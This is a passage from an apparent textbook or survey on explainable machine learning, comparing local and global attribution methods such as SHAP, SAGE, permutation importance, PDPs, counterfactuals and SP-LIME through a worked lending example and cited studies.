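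A SHAP value compares an applicant with an average over applicants, but it is commonly misread as the effect of changing the feature. The applicant's short history has a value of 8 points, yet a long history would reduce her predicted risk by 20. The value is smaller because half of the applicants in the average also have short histories, and because half of the interaction between her history and her employment status is assigned to employment status. An ICE curve would show her how a longer history changes her prediction. SHAP values are also hard to compute exactly because the number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, so software for most models estimates the values from a sample of sets.

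The simplest global version averages the sizes of the SHAP values over all cases, ignoring their signs:

importance of j = (1/n) Σᵢ |φⱼ(xᵢ)|.

Credit history has SHAP values of 8, −8, 4 and −4 in the lender's four groups, so its importance, the average of their absolute values, is 6 points. In the footballer study, the SHAP values for Ronaldo showed that his reactions and ball control raised his estimated value the most, and that age was the only feature that lowered it. Reactions, age and ball control were also the three most important features across all players, but a global importance score has no sign, so it does not show whether age raises or lowers any player's estimated value.

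Permutation importance measures reliance through errors. The analyst computes the model's average loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the actual outcomes. She then shuffles one column of the data among the cases, so that each applicant receives someone else's credit history, and computes the loss again:

importance of j = (average loss with column j shuffled) − (average loss with the original data).

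Suppose the lender's probabilities are correct, so that, for example, 32% of applicants with a prediction of 32% default. Shuffling gives half of all applicants the wrong credit history, which moves their predictions by 20 points if they are self-employed and by 4 if they are salaried. The squared error rises by half of 400 for the self-employed and half of 16 for the salaried, an average of 104 squared percentage points.

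Shuffling creates the same impossible applicants as a PDP. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, also object to any method that removes only one feature at a time. If two features carry identical information, removing one and retraining the model won't reduce accuracy, because the other provides the same information. Each feature will therefore seem unimportant, even if the model needs one of them. Measuring how well each feature predicts by itself undervalues features that are useful only in combination.

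Their alternative, SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), considers all sets of features. It applies the Shapley formula to the reduction in expected loss:

v(S) = E[loss when no features are known] − E[loss when the features in S are known].

SAGE values add up to the model's total improvement over always predicting the average. For the lender, knowing either feature alone reduces the squared error by 36 squared percentage points, and knowing both reduces it by 88, so each feature has a SAGE value of 44.

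Because the Shapley formula is linear, Covert and colleagues also show that a SAGE value equals the average of per-case SHAP values, provided that those values explain the loss in each case instead of the prediction. A loss can be computed only for cases with known outcomes, and the lender never learns whether a refused applicant would have defaulted. It can explain her prediction with SHAP, but it cannot include her in SAGE, so SAGE values from its loan records describe only the applicants it accepted.

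SAGE's treatment of correlated features depends on how the software fills in the unknown ones. The theoretical version draws their values from cases with similar known features. Two perfectly correlated features then receive equal importance, and a feature that the model never uses can receive some as well. A lender's unused record of postcodes could score highly because postcodes help predict income. The practical algorithm ignores the correlation when it draws values. Covert and colleagues say this makes the results reflect the model's mechanism more and the information in each feature less. An auditor looking for the features that the model uses would want the practical version.

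A high SAGE value also does not guarantee that a feature belongs in a smaller model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of per-prediction methods that includes SAGE as a boundary case, warns against using global Shapley scores to select features, citing counterexamples in which the Shapley axioms fail to identify a suitable subset.

### Counterfactuals for one person and for everyone

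A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to a case that would alter the model's decision. For the lender, it is the solution to

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 25%,

where x is the applicant's record, x′ is a changed version of it, and d measures the size of the change. The software searches over possible records and returns x′, or just the features in which it differs from x. Carrillo and colleagues regard these explanations as simple and useful for people who have received an unfavourable decision and want to know how to reverse it.

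A refused applicant in the small model has two counterfactuals: either a long credit history or a salaried job would lower her predicted risk to 12%. Which one she is shown depends on the distance measure d, and we can't determine from the model whether a new job is a larger change than several more years of borrowing. Software that ignores such questions may recommend something impossible, such as becoming younger. It may also find a record unlike any in the data, which the model approves only by an accident of extrapolation. Restricting the search to changes people can make and showing several alternatives reduce both problems.

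There is less agreement on the global counterpart. Bodria and colleagues list the counterfactual methods CEM, DiCE and FACE as local. One way to summarise counterfactuals for a whole population is to look for a single change δ, or a few rules with one change each, that would reverse as many refusals as possible:

coverage(δ) = (refused applicants whom the model would accept after δ) / (refused applicants).

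Suppose the full lending model has refused 200 people. Cutting each person's debt by €4,000 would reverse 130 of these decisions, a coverage of 65%. A second rule, which gives the self-employed two more years of credit history, would reverse another 50 and bring coverage to 90%. A regulator could compare the coverage of the same change across groups to learn whether the lender's advice works equally well for each.

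The summary is less useful to the applicants. Some of the 130 might have needed to repay only €500, and the remaining 20 would still be refused if they followed the advice. Averaging the individual counterfactuals would be worse. If one applicant needs €4,000 less debt and another needs €6,000 more income, the average of €2,000 less debt and €3,000 more income may help neither.

### Masking, behaviour and interactions

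Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, show that many of these methods are combinations of a few choices. Herbinger and colleagues use the same scheme in GRANITE, which looks for regions where different explanations agree, and write the choices as three operations carried out in order:

attribution = Interaction(Behaviour(Masking(f))).

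Masking produces a prediction from some of the features by removing the others. There are three common ways to fill the gaps:

- Baseline masking uses the values of one fixed reference case.
- Marginal masking averages over the values in the data, whatever the known features are.
- Conditional masking averages only over values that occur together with the known features.

Behaviour is the quantity that the explanation accounts for. It can be the output at one input x, the variance of the outputs over all inputs, or the expected loss. An explanation of the output at x is local, while explanations of the other two are global.

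The interaction step is the choice of how much of a feature's interactions to include in its effect. In the earlier example, this choice determined whether the short history received 6, 8 or 10 points. A pure effect is the change from revealing the feature when nothing else is known, so it excludes the feature's interactions. A full effect is the change from revealing it when everything else is already known, so it includes them whole. A partial effect, which is the Shapley value, includes a share of them.

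With marginal masking, the lender's model gives these masked predictions:

| Known features | Salaried, long history | Salaried, short history | Self-employed, long history | Self-employed, short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Credit history | 10% | 22% | 10% | 22% |
| Employment status | 10% | 10% | 22% | 22% |
| Both | 8% | 12% | 12% | 32% |

Local and global explanations can both start from this table. To explain a refused applicant, the analyst reads down the last column: 16, 22, 22 and 32. For a global explanation of how much the outputs vary, she computes the variance along each row: 0, 36, 36 and 88. For one based on loss, she compares each row with the actual outcomes and records how much the squared error falls from the first row. If the lender's probabilities are correct, this gives 0, 36, 36 and 88 again. The interaction step is then the same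 calculation in every case, and it gives these results for credit history:

| Behaviour | Pure | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output for a refused applicant | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Variance of outputs | 36 | 44 | 52 |
| Reduction in expected squared error | 36 | 44 | 52 |

Moving down a column changes only the level of explanation. That change also takes the units from percentage points to squared percentage points, so the 8 and the 44 are not directly comparable.

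The two global rows are equal only because the model's probabilities are correct. Suppose instead that the true default rates don't depend on credit history and are 10% for all salaried applicants and 22% for all self-employed applicants. The variance row stays the same because the model's outputs haven't changed. The loss row becomes −36, −44 and −52 because using credit history now makes the predictions worse. "Global importance" can therefore mean that the model relies on a feature or that the feature improves its predictions, and a report should specify which.

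The familiar pairs of methods do not all differ in behaviour alone. Fumagalli and colleagues classify them like this, after centring the ICE curve and the PDP:

| Method | Masking | Behaviour | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | Baseline | Output at x | Full |
| PDP | Marginal | Output at x | Pure |
| SHAP (marginal version) | Marginal | Output at x | Partial |
| Permutation importance | Marginal | Expected loss | Full |
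| SAGE (as computed in practice) | Marginal | Expected loss | Partial |

Only the step from SHAP to SAGE changes the level and nothing else. Going from SHAP to permutation importance also changes the credit for interactions, so a feature may rank low in one and high in the other because it has strong interactions. The PDP is global because it averages over the whole dataset, but the scheme treats each point on it as a local output with the interactions left out. Herbinger and colleagues place ICE under marginal masking instead of baseline masking. For a refused applicant, the baseline version compares 32% with the 12% for a long history, a difference of 20 points, while the marginal version compares it with the average of 22% for the self-employed, a difference of 10 points.

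Permutation importance doesn't fit the scheme exactly either. For credit history, the full effect on expected loss is 52, but shuffling gave 104. Shuffling measures the error of each altered prediction, whereas the scheme averages the altered predictions before measuring the error. With squared error and correct probabilities, shuffling therefore doubles every feature's score and leaves the ranking unchanged.

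The choice of masking can matter as much as the level. If the baseline is a salaried applicant with a long history, the pure, partial and full effects of a refused applicant's credit history change from 6, 8 and 10 to 4, 12 and 20. Conditional masking makes no difference in this example because the two features are independent, but it can make a large difference when features are correlated. Fumagalli and colleagues simulated four features, three of which affected the outcome. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional masking gave all four equally high pure effects, including the irrelevant one, because each feature carried information about the others. The full effects were small because each feature added little once the other three were known.

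Their other experiments show how a single attribution can hide an interaction. They gave a sentiment model the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because it reverses the meaning of "bad". At the global level, in a model of Californian house prices, median income had almost no pure effect on output variance but a strong full effect, mainly from interactions with location. An analyst can see such a gap by computing the pure and full effects, which require only two masked evaluations each. The partial effect requires 2ᵈ evaluations for d features, or more than a billion for 30 features, unless the analyst approximates it.

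The scheme leaves out counterfactuals, which change a case instead of dividing up an output. It also leaves out surrogate trees, and it covers LIME only in part because LIME's weights depend on a distance. Those methods need a separate account, in which going from local to global changes the weights or the set of cases that an explanation must fit.

### Training data or held-out data

Global curves are estimates because they average over a limited number of cases. Practitioners disagree about whether those cases should come from the model's training data. Training sets are usually larger, but the model may have overfitted them, meaning it learned their noise. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026) investigate this question for PDPs and ALE plots in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*.

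They compare an estimated curve with the curve that the true relationship in the data would produce, and split the error at each point into parts:

expected squared error = (model bias + estimation bias)² + model variance + estimation variance.

Model bias is a systematic error in what the model has learned, and model variance is how much the curve changes between training runs. The two estimation terms come from averaging over a finite sample. For a PDP, the estimation variance at a given feature value equals the variance of the ICE curves' heights there, divided by the number of cases. Once the curves are centred, only interactions contribute to this variance, so a PDP for a feature without interactions needs very few cases. ALE plots are more sensitive to small samples because their variance depends on the number of cases in each interval.

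In theory, held-out data are safer because they add no estimation bias to the PDP, while training data might. Heiß and colleagues tested whether the choice matters using three known functions and two kinds of model, an additive model with pairwise interactions and XGBoost. They tuned one version of each model properly and deliberately overfit another. With 1,250 or 10,000 cases, they either trained the model and estimated the curve on all the cases, or trained on 80% and estimated the curve on the other 20%. They also tried five-fold cross-validation, which trains five models, estimates each model's curve on the fifth of the data left out of its training, and averages the curves.

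Estimating feature effects on training data introduced negligible bias, even for the overfitted models, and sample size mattered more. For one feature in a tuned XGBoost model with 1,250 cases, the mean squared error of the PDP was 0.281 with training data, 0.301 with held-out data and 0.295 with cross-validation. For ALE, the errors were 0.016, 0.047 and 0.032, so using held-out data nearly tripled the error. Part of that increase comes from the model itself, which had only 1,000 training cases in the held-out condition. Cross-validation helped most with overfitted models. In one test with XGBoost, it roughly halved the variance of the PDP compared with training data.

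Heiß and colleagues conclude that estimating these curves on training data is safe in practice and often preferable, though they tested only two kinds of model and small numbers of features. They recommend cross-validation, which suits a researcher who wants to learn about the world but is less useful to an auditor, because the averaged curve describes five models, none of which the lender uses.

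The finding does not apply to loss-based importance scores. An overfitted model has an unrealistically low loss on its training data, so shuffling a column there can make a useless feature look important. Heiß and colleagues note that earlier work found that the choice of data affects permutation importance, and that SHAP can be biased on training data. An auditor of the lender's model could therefore compute PDPs on the training records, but should compute permutation importance on applicants outside the training data.

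## What is lost when explanations are averaged

Most of the global methods described so far use aggregation, combining many per-prediction explanations into one. A PDP averages ICE curves, and a global SHAP score averages the sizes of SHAP values. The main reason to aggregate is brevity. If the lender has 10,000 applicants and 30 features, SHAP produces 300,000 numbers, which is more than any regulator will read.

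Averaging can also reduce noise. Attributions often shift when the input or the model changes slightly, and *CohEx* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests averaging them over similar cases, much as a random forest averages many trees. If random sampling moves one applicant's LIME coefficient by about 4 points, it moves the average of 100 independently estimated coefficients by only about 0.4. But this works only if the analyst keeps the signs. If the attributions of an irrelevant feature scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, their average approaches zero with more cases, while the average of their absolute values stays near 0.8.

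Averaging explanations can cause aggregation bias, which is the term *REPID* (2022) uses for global explanations that do not hold for many of the individuals they cover. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) attributes this bias mainly to feature interactions that the model has learned. It also warns that a global explanation can hide discrimination. In its COMPAS example, per-prediction explanations could reveal a bias in the model that did not show in the averages.

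### A feature whose average effect is zero

An example from Herbinger and colleagues shows how completely a feature can disappear. The model is

f = 3·X₁·X₂ + X₃ + 2·X₄.

X₁ follows a standard normal distribution. X₂ and X₃ are each 1 or −1 with equal chance. X₄ is normally distributed with mean X₃ and variance 1. Raising X₁ by one unit raises the output by 3 when X₂ is 1 and lowers it by 3 when X₂ is −1.

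The term 3·X₁·X₂ has a variance of 9. Since X₄ equals X₃ plus independent noise e, the other terms sum to 3·X₃ + 2·e, which has a variance of 9 + 4 = 13. The interaction between X₁ and X₂ therefore accounts for about 41% of the output variance (9 of 22).

The PDP of X₁ shows none of this. The ICE curve for one case is

ICE(z) = 3·z·x₂ + x₃ + 2·x₄,

a straight line that rises for half of the cases and falls for the other half. X₂, X₃ and X₄ all average zero, so the PDP is flat at zero for every value of z. Anyone who saw only the PDP would conclude that the model ignores X₁.

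SHAP with marginal masking does better. Revealing X₁ before X₂ does not change the prediction, because the unknown X₂ averages to zero. Revealing it after X₂ changes the prediction by 3·x₁·x₂. SHAP weights both orders equally, so X₁ and X₂ each receive a value of 1.5·x₁·x₂. When x₁ = 2, the SHAP value of X₁ is 3 if x₂ = 1 and −3 if x₂ = −1.

These values average zero over all cases. The SHAP values of X₃ and X₄ do too, so a zero average alone does not indicate an interaction. SHAP values measure departures from an average prediction, and the departures cancel. The mean absolute value, which is 1.5 times the average size of X₁, or about 1.2, keeps the size of the feature's contribution but loses its direction. A PDP can restore the direction for X₄, where it rises by 2 for every unit, but not for X₁, which has no single direction.

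Now suppose the analyst considers only cases with X₂ = 1. The model there is 3·X₁ + X₃ + 2·X₄, so the effect of X₁ is 3·x₁, and its mean absolute SHAP value doubles to about 2.4. The attribution of X₂ is zero, because it defines the region and no longer varies. Where X₂ = −1, the effect of X₁ is −3·x₁. A reader who looked only at the attributions inside each region would think X₂ was irrelevant, although it determines whether X₁ raises or lowers the output. The explanation should therefore include the conditions that define each region along with the curves.

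The result depends on the baseline, as it did with the lender's self-employed applicants. If the analyst only averages the original SHAP values over the region, X₁ and X₂ still receive equal credit.

### Measuring what an average hides

Heterogeneity measures how far individual effects lie from their average. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) gives a formula for it. The analyst shifts each ICE curve up or down so that its own average height is zero, which gives a centred curve h. She then averages the centred curves into a single curve, μ. The heterogeneity of feature j is

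Hⱼ = √E[(h(Xⱼ) − μ(Xⱼ))²],

where the expectation runs over the cases and over the values of the feature. Hⱼ is the typical distance between one case's curve and the average curve, in the units of the model's output.

For X₁, the centred curves are 3·z·x₂ and their average is zero. The squared distance at z is 9·z², which averages 9, and the heterogeneity is the square root of that average, 3. This is large relative to the standard deviation of the model's output, which is about 4.7, but the flat average curve does not show it.

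Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024), in *Effector*, a software package for plotting feature effects, report heterogeneity next to importance, which they define as the spread of the average curve itself. Both scores have the units of the output, so a reader can compare them directly. With PDPs and marginal SHAP values, the example gives:

| | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ | X₄ | X₁ where X₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
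| Mean SHAP value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| Importance (spread of the PDP) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Heterogeneity | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A feature with low importance and low heterogeneity needs no further attention. If its importance is high and its heterogeneity is low, a single global curve describes it well. If its heterogeneity is high, the analyst should look for regions or show individual curves. Gkolemis and colleagues recommend starting with features that score high on both measures, but the analyst should also check those with high heterogeneity and low importance, such as X₁, which ranks last on importance alone.

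Gkolemis and colleagues' main example is a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. The hour of the day has an importance of 122 rentals and a heterogeneity of 96, because its effect differs between working days and days off. Heterogeneity identifies individual plots that are misleading. To measure how far the whole set of plots can be trusted, they also add up the average curves of all the features and calculate how much of the variance in the model's predictions the sum reproduces. For this network, global curves reproduce 70.3%, and separate curves for a few regions raise this to 90.2%. In the four-feature example, global curves reproduce 59%, and splitting the cases by X₂ raises this to 100%.

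An analyst can report heterogeneity in a single row of a table. *fmeffects* (2023), a package for the statistical language R, computes how much each prediction changes when a feature increases by a chosen step. It then prints the average change with its standard deviation and quartiles. For the simplified lending model, the row would be:

| Change | Average effect | Standard deviation | Lower quartile | Upper quartile |
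|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long to short credit history | +12 points | 8 points | +4 points | +20 points |

The quartiles show a regulator that the 12 combines two very different effects, so she can ask which applicants have each effect. Few programs provide such figures by default. Gkolemis and colleagues checked the documentation of nine other feature-effect libraries in July 2026 and found none that reported heterogeneity as a number. Their comparison did not include *fmeffects*.

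The heterogeneity measure is itself an average, so it can miss small groups. Suppose a change adds 12 points for 99% of applicants and subtracts 8 for the rest. The standard deviation is 2 points and both quartiles are 12, yet the reported effect has the wrong sign for one applicant in a hundred. Adding the smallest and largest effects to the table would reveal this. When features are correlated, ICE curves also pass through impossible combinations of feature values, where their spread may mean little. *Interpretability-by-Design* recommends a version of the measure based on ALE for strongly correlated features.

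### SHAP summaries

The standard global SHAP plot is a bar chart of mean absolute SHAP values. *φ-Table* (2025) criticises this format for ranking features by magnitude without summarising direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability. The bars also combine how large an effect is with how common it is. A feature that contributes 20 points to the predictions for 1% of applicants and nothing to the rest gets the same bar as one that contributes 0.2 points to every applicant's prediction.

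In *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019), Scott Lundberg and colleagues proposed a fuller display, a summary plot in which each feature has a row with one dot per person, placed at that person's SHAP value. In a model of mortality risk, the dots showed that being male raised predicted risk, which a bar cannot show. Many medical tests had long tails of dots on the high-risk side. These tests had little global importance because abnormal results were rare, but they had a very large effect on predicted risk for the few people with abnormal results. The rare effects always raised predicted risk, which suggests that an abnormal test result can shorten a life far more than any result can lengthen it.

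Lundberg and colleagues also plot a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own value. For X₁ in the four-feature example, the plot shows two crossing lines, one rising by 1.5 per unit and the other falling by 1.5. In the mortality model, people with a systolic blood pressure of 180 had widely differing SHAP values for blood pressure, because high blood pressure raises the model's predicted risk more at younger ages. A vertical spread of dots at one feature value is therefore a sign of an interaction.

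These plots need a SHAP value for every case, which used to take a lot of computation. *Explainable AI for Trees* introduced TreeExplainer, which computes exact SHAP values for tree models like the lender's without going through every set of features. Lundberg and colleagues estimate that, for the experiments on one kidney-disease dataset, sampling-based methods would have taken almost two days of processor time to compute the SHAP values and more than three years to separate out the interactions.

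In another test, they kept the features separate while averaging over cases. Their model predicted how long hospital procedures would take, and partway through the data they deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms. The swap was not detectable from the model's overall error. When they used SHAP to divide the error among the features, the contribution of the feature for one of those rooms changed sharply at the swap.

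Showing the full distribution does not guarantee that people will use it. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, interviewed ten developers who used explanation software, and all ten relied on rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. For a follow-up with seven of them, Okeson and colleagues prepared rankings based on other statistics:

- The range is the difference between a feature's highest and lowest SHAP values, which picks out features that matter a great deal to at least a few people.
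- The typical range leaves out the top and bottom 5% of values, so that a handful of outliers cannot dominate it.
- The frequency in the top three is the share of people for whom the feature is among the three largest contributors.

Features ranked considerably differently depending on the measure used. In a model that predicts whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, capital gains had a higher mean absolute value (0.73) than hours worked (0.43), but were among the top three contributors for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours worked. Capital losses ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because of a few extreme cases.

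The developers had dot plots like those of Lundberg and colleagues from the start, yet most described the model in terms of the few features with the longest bars. After seeing the additional rankings, they became less sure of those descriptions. One also found patients with a recorded diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is probably a data error. Seven people is a very small sample, and all of them saw the standard ranking first. Several doubted they would have time to compare four rankings in their normal work. Developers use averages because they are brief, even though that brevity makes them misleading.

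Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested directly what averaging does to SHAP values. They used GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and decomposed its internal activity into 32,768 features. They trained two simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from these features, and computed SHAP values for the classifiers. Then they switched off individual features in the language model and measured how its preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful" changed. For each of 100 sentences, they correlated the measured effects with that sentence's own SHAP values and with SHAP values averaged over many sentences. These are the average correlations for features that were active in the sentence:

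| | Sentence's own values | Averaged values |
|---|---|---|
| Size of effect, linear classifier | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Size of effect, small neural network | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Direction of effect, linear classifier | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Direction of effect, small neural network | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Averaging preserved the ranking by size and, for the neural network, significantly improved it, which fits the argument that averages remove noise. But it made the direction misleading. None of the correlations is strong, and the SHAP values explained the added classifiers, while the measured effects came from the language model. The test is therefore better evidence of how the columns differ than of how accurate SHAP is.

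### Choosing representative cases

Instead of averaging explanations, an analyst can show a few of them in full. SP-LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced together with LIME, selects a set of cases that a person has time to read. It begins by computing a LIME explanation for every case. With Wᵢⱼ as the weight of feature j in the explanation of case i, it gives each feature an importance of

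Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|).

The coverage of a set of cases is the total importance of the features that appear in at least one of their explanations. SP-LIME starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the case that increases coverage the most, until it reaches the number of cases the reader is willing to examine. This procedure achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. It avoids repetition because a case whose features the reader has already seen adds no coverage.

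*Why Should I Trust You?* tested the method on people recruited online, who had to choose the better of two programs that sort texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One program had learned accidental clues, such as the names of frequent posters. It scored higher than the other on the standard test data (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on newly collected web pages (57.3% against 69.0%). Participants saw explanations of six documents, with six words highlighted in each. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, reports that 75% chose the better program when the documents were selected at random. The share was higher when SP-LIME selected them. In simulations, SP-LIME's advantage over random selection was largest when users saw only a few cases.

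Selecting cases doesn't remove aggregation bias, though. In the four-feature example, LIME with a narrow neighbourhood gives X₁ a weight of 3 when X₂ is 1 and −3 when X₂ is −1. SP-LIME ignores signs, so either case covers X₁, and adding one with the opposite sign doesn't increase that coverage. A reader who sees only a case with a positive weight might assume the effect is always positive. The method also takes time, because it must explain every case before choosing any. *Why Should I Trust You?* reports just under 3 seconds per explanation for a forest of 1,000 trees on a laptop, which comes to about eight hours for 10,000 applicants.

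### Reweighting the scores

SP-LIME's importance score can favor common features over influential ones because it adds up the weights from every case in which a feature appears. Suppose the word "the" appears in 900 documents with a weight of 0.01 each time, and "refund" appears in 20 with a weight of 0.3. Their scores, the square roots of the summed weights, are √9 = 3.0 and √6 ≈ 2.4, so "the" ranks higher. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (2023) likewise describes how a common word can collect enough noisy scores to look important even if the model ignores it.

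van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, a framework they call GALE, compare this score with two alternatives. One is the average absolute weight over the cases in which the feature appears, which gives "the" 0.01 and "refund" 0.3. This assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. A word that is decisive for documents about baseball but irrelevant elsewhere will get a low average.

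The other alternative, homogeneity weighting, favours features that point to one class. For each feature, it calculates how the LIME importance divides among the classes and computes the entropy H of that division, which is low when one class receives nearly all of it. It then multiplies the original score:

weighted importance = [1 − (H − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)] · Iⱼ,

where H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any feature. Common words tend to lose most of their score because they occur in documents of every class.

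To compare the scores, van der Linden and colleagues removed words from each document in order of global importance and recorded how far the model's confidence in its original prediction fell. A good ranking should produce a steep fall at the start. They tested one model that classifies sentences as positive or negative and another that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. On both tasks, removing words in the order given by the original LIME score did only slightly better than removing them at random, and the first words removed had no more effect than random ones. Both alternatives did clearly better, with the average slightly ahead on the two-class task and homogeneity weighting ahead on the 20 topics.

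A likely reason is that, with two classes, a weight against one class is a weight for the other, so each explanation covers both. With 20 topics, an explanation covers only the predicted topic, and averaging across topics dilutes the importance of a word that matters to only one. The comparison matters less to the lender because every applicant has an income and a credit history. If each explanation weights every feature, the original score and the average rank the features in the same order.

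### When a near-zero average justifies dropping a feature

Researchers often use mean absolute SHAP values to decide which features to discard. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that a model can use a feature whose score is zero, even though absolute values cannot cancel when averaged. In the paper's counterexample, the data lie on a ring in two dimensions, and the model's output clearly varies with both features, but the SHAP value of one feature is zero at every point on the ring.

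This is possible because SHAP with marginal masking also runs the model on combinations that never occur in the data. A smaller example shows how. Suppose a third of a lender's applicants are salaried and under 65, a third are self-employed and under 65, and a third are retired and aged 65 or over. The model predicts these risks:

| | Salaried | Self-employed | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 18% | 22% | 20% (no such applicants) |
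| 65 or over | 30% (no such applicants) | 10% (no such applicants) | 20% |

The model uses employment status, since self-employment adds 4 points to the prediction for applicants under 65. When nothing is known about a salaried applicant under 65, the average prediction is 20%. Revealing that she is salaried raises it to 22%, the average of the predictions for the two age groups (18% and 30%) weighted by how common each group is. If her age is known first, revealing her employment status lowers the prediction from 20% to 18%. The two changes, +2 and −2 points, average to zero. The same calculation gives zero for every real applicant, so the aggregate score for employment status is also zero.

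To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues include the missing combinations in the average. They shuffle each column separately, which makes the features independent, and then run the usual SHAP software on the shuffled data. In the small example, employment status now has SHAP values of 6 and −6 for the salaried and self-employed people aged 65 or over, and its mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0 to about 1.3 points. They prove that if a feature's SHAP values are zero for every combination that shuffling can produce, the model does not depend on that feature for any of those combinations.

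They also prove a version of this result for scores that are small but not zero. Suppose a model has d features and outputs between 0 and 1, and the mean absolute SHAP value of one feature on the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then there is a function that doesn't use the feature and whose mean squared difference from the model is less than d²·ε. A similar result, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for KernelSHAP, the most popular program for approximating SHAP values, even if it approximates them badly.

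The guarantee is weak for models with many features. With 30 features, the bound is 900·ε. Always predicting 50% would keep the mean squared difference at or below 0.25, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.0003, or 0.03 percentage points. The actual difference may be much smaller than the bound. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for selecting features, and that their result is meant for people who already use SHAP in this way.

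Such exact cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues had to search for their example with an optimisation program. But someone could arrange it on purpose, and the paper cites earlier work that used the same weakness to make an unfair model look fair. An auditor who doesn't trust the lender should therefore shuffle the columns before concluding that the model ignores a feature. She can still make the opposite error, because a feature that affects only impossible applicants will also get a positive score. In that case she investigates a harmless feature rather than overlooking a harmful one.

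## Whether the global question is harder to answer exactly

For some models, explaining the whole model is computationally easier than explaining one prediction, even though a global explanation has to hold for every input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) showed this mathematically by working out how hard it is to compute explanations that have exact definitions, unlike the approximations that LIME produces.

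Their results sort yes-or-no questions into standard classes:

- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the questions for which a "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- coNP contains the questions for which a "no" has such a proof.

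A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Most computer scientists believe no polynomial-time algorithm exists for NP-complete or coNP-complete questions. The known algorithms can take exponential time, so each added feature might double the running time.

### Sufficient reasons

A local sufficient reason for an input x is a set of features S whose values alone fix the prediction for x. A global sufficient reason is a set of features that does this for every input:

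local: f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every z,

global: f(x_S, z_rest) = f(x) for every x and every z,

where (x_S, z_rest) is a record that takes the features in S from x and the others from z.

Suppose a small lender refuses an applicant whenever f = 1, where

f = x₁ AND (x₂ OR x₃).

Here x₁ is 1 for the self-employed, x₂ is 1 for a short credit history, and x₃ is 1 for heavy debt. The applicant (0,1,1) is salaried, with a short credit history and heavy debt. Feature 1 is a sufficient reason for accepting her, because the lender accepts everyone with a salary. For the refused applicant (1,1,0), a sufficient reason needs both features 1 and 2, since changing either could reverse the decision. The global answer is all three features.

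The smallest global sufficient reason is the set of features that the model ever depends on. If changing one feature alone would alter the prediction for even one input, every global sufficient reason must include that feature. The analyst can leave out all the others, because changing them one at a time never alters the prediction, so changing several of them doesn't either. The smallest global reason is therefore unique, as Bassan and colleagues prove.

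A single prediction can have many smallest sufficient reasons. The prediction for applicant (1,1,1) has two, {1,2} and {1,3}. If a model has 30 yes-or-no features and predicts 1 whenever at least 15 of them are 1, then any 15 features form a smallest sufficient reason for an input of thirty 1s, which gives 155,117,520 reasons for that one prediction.

The smallest global reason is guaranteed to be unique only if every combination of feature values counts as an input, including impossible ones. Suppose a model uses only whether an applicant is retired, and that all retired applicants, and no others, receive a pension. Among real applicants, either retirement status or pension status alone would determine every decision, so there would be two smallest global reasons.

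### Contrastive reasons and duality

A contrastive reason for an input is a set of features that someone could change to alter the prediction. It resembles a counterfactual but includes only the features, not their new values. A global contrastive reason is a set of features that is a contrastive reason for every input.

Bassan and colleagues prove a duality theorem that connects the two levels. Every global sufficient reason shares at least one feature with every local contrastive reason. If they shared none, someone could change the prediction by changing only features in the contrastive reason, while keeping all the values in the sufficient reason. Likewise, every global contrastive reason shares at least one feature with every local sufficient reason.

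For the small lender, these are the irreducible reasons, meaning those from which no feature can be removed:

| Input | f | Sufficient reasons | Contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | 0 | {1}, {2,3} | {1,2}, {1,3} |
| (0,0,1), (0,1,0), (0,1,1) | 0 | {1} | {1} |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | {2,3} | {2}, {3} |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | {1,3} | {1}, {3} |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | {1,2} | {1}, {2} |
| (1,1,1) | 1 | {1,2}, {1,3} | {1}, {2,3} |

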